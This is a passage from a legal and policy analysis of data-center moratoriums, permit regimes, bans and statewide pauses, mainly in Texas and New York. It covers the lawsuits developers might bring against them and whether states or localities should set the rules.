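Cities adopt both kinds of ban through ordinary zoning amendments, which normally need only a simple majority. A Texas council can therefore prohibit data centers permanently with fewer votes than it needs to pause them for 90 days. Legislators who wanted to protect developers from moratoriums may have pushed some cities toward harsher measures.

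### Which route is easiest to defend

| Route | Texas cities | Council vote | What a developer would probably challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Fort Worth and Denton, both in progress | Three-fourths of all members | A missed step or weak findings |
| Case-by-case permit | San Antonio, Lewisville and Mesquite | Normally a simple majority | The refusal of a particular project |
| Ban | San Marcos, and Austin for large facilities | Normally a simple majority | The exclusion of a lawful industry |
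| Stricter standards by right | Recommended in Fort Worth | Normally a simple majority | A standard outside the city's powers |

Stricter standards probably carry the least legal risk, as long as they cover things a city may regulate, such as noise and distance from homes. Permit requirements are probably the next safest option. State law gives cities zoning power, so developers cannot easily claim that a city exceeded its authority, as RCM Hill claimed against Hill County. A permit requirement also leaves the land open to other uses, which weakens a takings claim. A developer may also have no ripe claim until it has applied for a permit.

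A moratorium gives developers more possible procedural mistakes to challenge than a total ban does, because the statute sets many deadlines and requires specific findings. But a moratorium lasts at most 180 days, which limits the damages they could win. A total ban is simpler to adopt, but a city cannot defend it by saying that it needs time to study, and the damages could be larger because a developer loses its project permanently.

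### What a refused permit invites

When a city decides permits case by case, its legal risk shifts from the rule itself to each permit decision. A council's refusal gives the developer a final decision to challenge, which helps it meet the ripeness rule, though its claims would still be difficult to win.

A due process claim would probably fail because the council had discretion to refuse. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, also gives cities wide latitude on land use. In *Shelton v. City of College Station* (1986), a case about a parking variance for a pool hall, it held that a zoning decision stands if the city could have had a rational reason for it. Texas courts are similarly deferential. Under *City of Pharr v. Tippitt* (1981), a zoning ordinance survives if reasonable people could disagree about whether it serves public health, safety or welfare.

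Equal protection claims are a greater risk when a council votes on each data center than when a city bans them all, because each approval gives rejected developers a project to compare with their own. If Dallas approved a 70-megawatt data center beside homes and refused a quieter one in a similar location, the second developer could bring a class-of-one claim. A council that cited only public anger would also repeat the mistake that lost Cleburne, Texas, its case over a special use permit.

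Cities can also face legal claims over the conditions they attach to permits. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Town of Flower Mound v. Stafford Estates* (2004) that a town had to compensate a developer it had required to rebuild a road, because the cost was out of proportion to the development's effects. A data center company could bring the same claim if a city required it to pay for water lines or roads far beyond what its project needed in exchange for a permit.

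A city can also refuse a project that most of its council supports. In San Marcos, the planning commission recommended against a five-building campus in March 2025. The council voted 5–2 in August for the necessary annexation and rezoning, one vote short of the supermajority it needed to override the commission, Government Technology reported. The landowners were able to reapply in October without winning in court, and in January 2026 the commission recommended approval 6–2.

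Cities can reduce the risk by asking every applicant for the same evidence. In a table, the City of Angleton calls Missouri City's rules a "strong model" for combining SUP review with specific technical requirements, including a noise assessment, an inventory of generators and a financial guarantee for removing the facility. A council with those documents can base a refusal on a project's measured effects.

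However, if Dallas adopts more detailed standards and promises approval to any project that meets them, developers gain the property interest that a due process claim requires. Dallas could avoid this by listing the factors the council will consider and stating that meeting them does not guarantee approval. Developers would then have less certainty about what they can build, and that certainty is the main advantage of the by-right zoning they have now.

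## Statewide pauses and limits on local power

Local governments get their land-use powers from the state, so the legislature can change the outcome of a developer's lawsuit. It can give counties a power they lacked, take power away from cities, or impose a statewide pause. By August 2026, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states, according to McGuireWoods. New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium in July, and on August 3 the governor of Texas halted grid approvals for large data centers.

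| State measure | Effect on suits against local governments | What developers can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize county moratoriums | Ends the ultra vires claim against moratoriums adopted under the new law | Missed procedures, vested rights and all federal constitutional claims |
| Bar local moratoriums | Gives developers a simple claim that the local rule conflicts with state law | Compensation for the time before the moratorium ended |
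| Require local consent for state permits | Lets a town block a project without a moratorium | That a particular refusal was irrational or unequal |
| Impose a statewide pause | Leaves local moratoriums in place, but makes it harder to blame them for a delay | Claims against the state, mostly for court orders and not damages |

### Giving counties the missing power

RCM Hill's strongest claim against Hill County was that no Texas statute let a county stop construction. The legislature could end that argument by giving counties this power through an ordinary law, which the Texas Constitution allows.

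Texas's 2025 law restricting city moratoriums does not include counties, and legislators have so far not changed that. State senator Paul Bettencourt and state representative Jared Patterson wrote on February 10 that the legislature would have included counties in the law if they could impose moratoriums, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers*. Patterson wrote the 2025 law, and Bettencourt sponsored it in the Senate.

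Some counties have asked for more authority. Commissioners in Hays County, south of Austin, postponed a 30-day moratorium on developments that use a lot of water because they doubted they could legally adopt it. They urged the governor and legislature to give counties more power over zoning, major developments and utilities, according to GovTech's *Hays County Calls For Special Session on Data Center Regulation*. Other counties dropped similar plans after RCM Hill sued, according to MultiState, a government relations firm. A developer could bring the same ultra vires claim in Austin County, a rural county west of Houston that did pause new AI data centers.

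Governor Greg Abbott has not backed the counties' request. His June recommendations for the 2027 legislative session called for tighter regulation of the industry but not for more local control (Martinez, 2026, *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*). Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9, the first day they could (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). The session opens on January 12, and a new law normally takes effect at least 90 days after the session ends, unless two-thirds of each house votes to speed it up. A Texas county that adopts a moratorium will therefore probably have to defend it under existing law until late summer 2027.

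A new grant of power would not automatically validate an older moratorium, so a county would usually have to vote again. It would also have to meet any conditions attached to the power. If Texas copied North Carolina's requirements for written findings and a work schedule, developers would sue over those instead.

Developers could still bring federal claims, because a state legislature cannot waive their constitutional rights. State authorization of a moratorium could even strengthen a takings claim, because the developer would not also be arguing, as RCM Hill did, that the moratorium was illegal.

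### Taking power away and requiring local consent

A city has little federal protection if its state takes away its power over data centers. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state may expand, reduce or withdraw a city's powers as it pleases. Some state constitutions protect home rule, so a city's best defense is usually in its state constitution.

A state ban on local moratoriums would help developers more than any constitutional argument. They would only have to show that the local rule conflicted with the statute, not that it was irrational or had destroyed their land's value. But a legislature that bars only moratoriums leaves cities free to use permits and permanent bans, as several Texas cities have done.

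The state measures that WilmerHale describes mostly add conditions for developers and do not override local refusals. Under a Michigan bill, local governments could not approve a data center's site plan, and utilities could not connect the data center, until the operator signed a binding community benefits agreement. At least six other states considered similar requirements in 2026. The Michigan bill would also limit local power, because a township that wanted a data center could not approve one without an agreement. It could hurt Raeden's suit against Gibraltar by adding a standard that the company's site plan might not meet.

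Pennsylvania has made local government consent a condition of state permits for data centers. McGuireWoods reports that the new law also requires data centers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and meet binding environmental standards. The consent requirement matters because Pennsylvania towns have little power to impose a moratorium. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), the state's supreme court held that the planning code did not let a township suspend development while it rewrote its rules. A town that can withhold consent may not need a moratorium, but a rejected developer could still challenge the refusal, especially if the town had consented to a similar project.

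### What the Texas halt covers

Abbott imposed the halt in a letter to the heads of ERCOT and its overseer, the Public Utility Commission of Texas. He ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of all data centers seeking a grid connection "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward," according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). ERCOT must refuse to connect any project that violates its rules, the commission's rules or state law. The letter set no deadline for the audit.

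The governor cited grid reliability as his reason. Companies had asked ERCOT for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand, and data centers accounted for about 90% of the new requests. The audit must also cover each project's public subsidies, power and water supplies, protections for neighbors, and ownership (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Some data centers had failed to answer an earlier state survey on water and power (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026).

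Abbott's announcement cites no statute that allows a governor to stop data centers. In practice, the halt relies on the powers of ERCOT and the commission. ERCOT paused its Batch Zero study the same day and then asked the commission to excuse it from several of its own deadlines. According to Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, ERCOT had already planned to check developers' paperwork, and Abbott's directive moved up the timetable and added questions. A developer who sued would therefore have to challenge ERCOT's use of its own rules as well as the governor's letter.

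The halt is narrower than the letter suggests. ERCOT (2026) told the commission in an August 20 presentation that it had paused approvals to switch on data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Seventeen projects, with a combined peak demand of 6,608 megawatts, had completed every other step. Factories and other large power users could still get approval. So could data centers of 25 to 75 megawatts, although they had to answer the audit's questions. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 data centers and mines of that size, averaging about 56 megawatts.

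ERCOT also kept processing the paused projects during the audit, with the commission's permission, according to the law firm Pillsbury. As of August, ERCOT had not asked to move the April 9, 2027, deadline for the Batch Zero study results.

The halt exempted data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate their own power off the grid, and those in parts of Texas that ERCOT does not serve, according to Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). About 300 large projects could face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

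The August letter also did not stop construction. Gibson Dunn, which advises data center companies, concluded that it was not a moratorium on development. Public Citizen (2026), which wants a moratorium, told a Texas House committee that the state did not have one. But for a developer whose completed building has no power, the effect may be much the same as a moratorium.

On September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the state water agency finished their audits, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Gov. Abbott Orders Halt to Texas Data Center Permits Pending State Audits* (2026). The order greatly reduced the advantage of staying off the grid, because a data center that burns gas for its own power normally needs an air permit from the commission. The commission had to report on its compliance by October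 19.

Both halts were probably still in force in early December. In August, ERCOT planned to file its audit reports on December 10, a week before the utility commission was to meet. In late September, it still expected to finish in December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* noted that, under this timetable, no large data center would win approval to switch on before the November election. Large projects that fail the audit or do not respond will lose their place in Batch Zero.

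### New York's moratorium and Maine's veto

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium bill before New York acted, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026, leaving the existing powers of Maine's towns unchanged.

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4. The bill would have stopped permits for data centers expected to draw more than 20 megawatts, WilmerHale reported. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On July 14, she instead issued Executive Order No. 62, which places a one-year pause on discretionary environmental permits for data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts. The state will use the year to study data centers' effects on energy, water and air. It will also write a framework for negotiations between developers and communities over matters such as infrastructure, local hiring and childcare.

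The bill would have covered a 45-megawatt data center, but the order does not. The developer of such a project may still face a local moratorium, because the order covers state environmental permits and does not replace local zoning. A developer that persuades a court to strike down a town's moratorium may still have to wait for state environmental permits.

WilmerHale describes suits against moratoriums in Texas, North Carolina and California but none against New York's. A suit against New York's would most likely challenge Hochul's authority to impose it. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down an executive order that required many state employees to disclose their finances, because the governor had made policy without the legislature's approval. A developer could argue that Hochul did the same when she replaced a bill she had not signed with her own order.

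The state could reply that Hochul only told agencies how to use discretion they already had, a defense supported by the order's limit to discretionary permits. The state's position would be weaker against a developer with a complete application, since New York law sets deadlines for deciding environmental permits and a governor cannot ordinarily suspend a statute. Hochul could have avoided this dispute by signing the bill, because the legislature can change permit laws it wrote.

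### Why it is harder to get money from a state

The threat of damages, which pressured Hill County, is much weaker against a state. The Supreme Court held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that Section 1983 does not allow suits against states. A developer can ask a federal judge to order state officials to stop violating the Constitution, but generally cannot collect damages from the state treasury.

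A data center developer might get around this with a takings claim. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), landowners said that a highway barrier had flooded their property, and the U.S. Supreme Court let them seek compensation through a claim that Texas law already provided. A developer would still have to prove a taking, which is difficult when a pause lasts a year or less. Suing ERCOT for damages would be no easier, because the Texas Supreme Court held 5–4 in *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023) that the grid operator shares the state's immunity from suit.

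Due process and equal protection claims against a statewide pause face the same lenient test as claims against a local one, and a state can offer better reasons. A town that cites the electric grid must explain how keeping out one project would help the grid. Texas and New York regulate utilities, so a grid study could lead to rules that those states have the power to adopt.

WilmerHale also expects developers to try claims under the Federal Power Act and the dormant commerce clause. The act gives federal regulators authority over interstate electricity transmission and wholesale sales. It would be of little use against the Texas halt, because ERCOT's grid is largely outside that authority, or against New York's order, which concerns environmental permits. The dormant commerce clause is a constitutional rule that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it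 excessively. That claim looks weak too, because neither state's pause favors local developers over out-of-state ones.

### Federal bills

Congress could override states and towns, but the 2026 bills that the two law firms describe would not force a town to accept a data center. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on March 25 to halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards against the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24. If either became law, most suits seeking permission to build would be pointless until the halt ended.

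Another bill, from Representative Robert Bresnahan, would make community benefits agreements a condition of federal tax credits for data centers, WilmerHale reported. The Ratepayer Protection Act has advanced out of committee, according to McGuireWoods.

A federal override could resemble the law on cell towers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 limits local governments' power to block wireless service, and in 2018 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that federal law generally bars moratoriums on building telecommunications networks. A similar law for data centers would give developers a federal claim even in states that authorize local moratoriums. The Trump administration's orders to speed up federal permits create no such claim, because a project with every federal permit still needs local zoning approval.

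### Who should decide

The main argument for state control is that local rules push projects toward the places least able to regulate them. Nearly half of the 248 or more data centers planned in Texas are in unincorporated areas, where county officials have little power, according to *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026). Cheap land and open space also attract developers to these areas, but stricter rules in San Antonio or Fort Worth could still send more projects outside the city limits.

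Statewide rules would also be more predictable. Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* argues that when one city bans data centers, another pauses them and a third welcomes them, both neighbors and developers face uncertainty. It favors clearer law, though not necessarily more regulation. A state is also better placed to manage a power grid or an aquifer that many counties share. But it cannot stop developers from moving to another state.

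The case for local control is strongest on noise, traffic and distance from homes, because those effects depend on the site. Abbott's announcement acknowledged that "each community is unique" when it asked about such protections. A statewide threshold of 50 or 75 megawatts applies whether the nearest house is 200 feet or two miles away. Local officials may also have more experience with data centers than the state does. Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications, DCD reported, although the county had earlier concluded that state law did not allow a moratorium. The vote could invite a claim that the county exceeded its legal authority (an ultra vires claim).

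Public Citizen says Texas counties have to use tax breaks and development agreements as leverage because they cannot regulate data centers directly. A county may therefore have to give up revenue to get a noise limit that a city could impose. San Angelo LIVE! reports that Abbott plans to work with the legislature to end financial incentives for data centers. If that includes local tax abatements, counties will lose one of their few bargaining tools unless they get new powers.

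Texas could leave the grid and water supplies to state agencies and let counties set noise and setback standards for data centers, but not ban them. Developers would know the rules before they bought land, and residents outside city limits would gain protections that many city residents already have. The state would also need to set minimum standards, or developers could seek out the county with the weakest rules.
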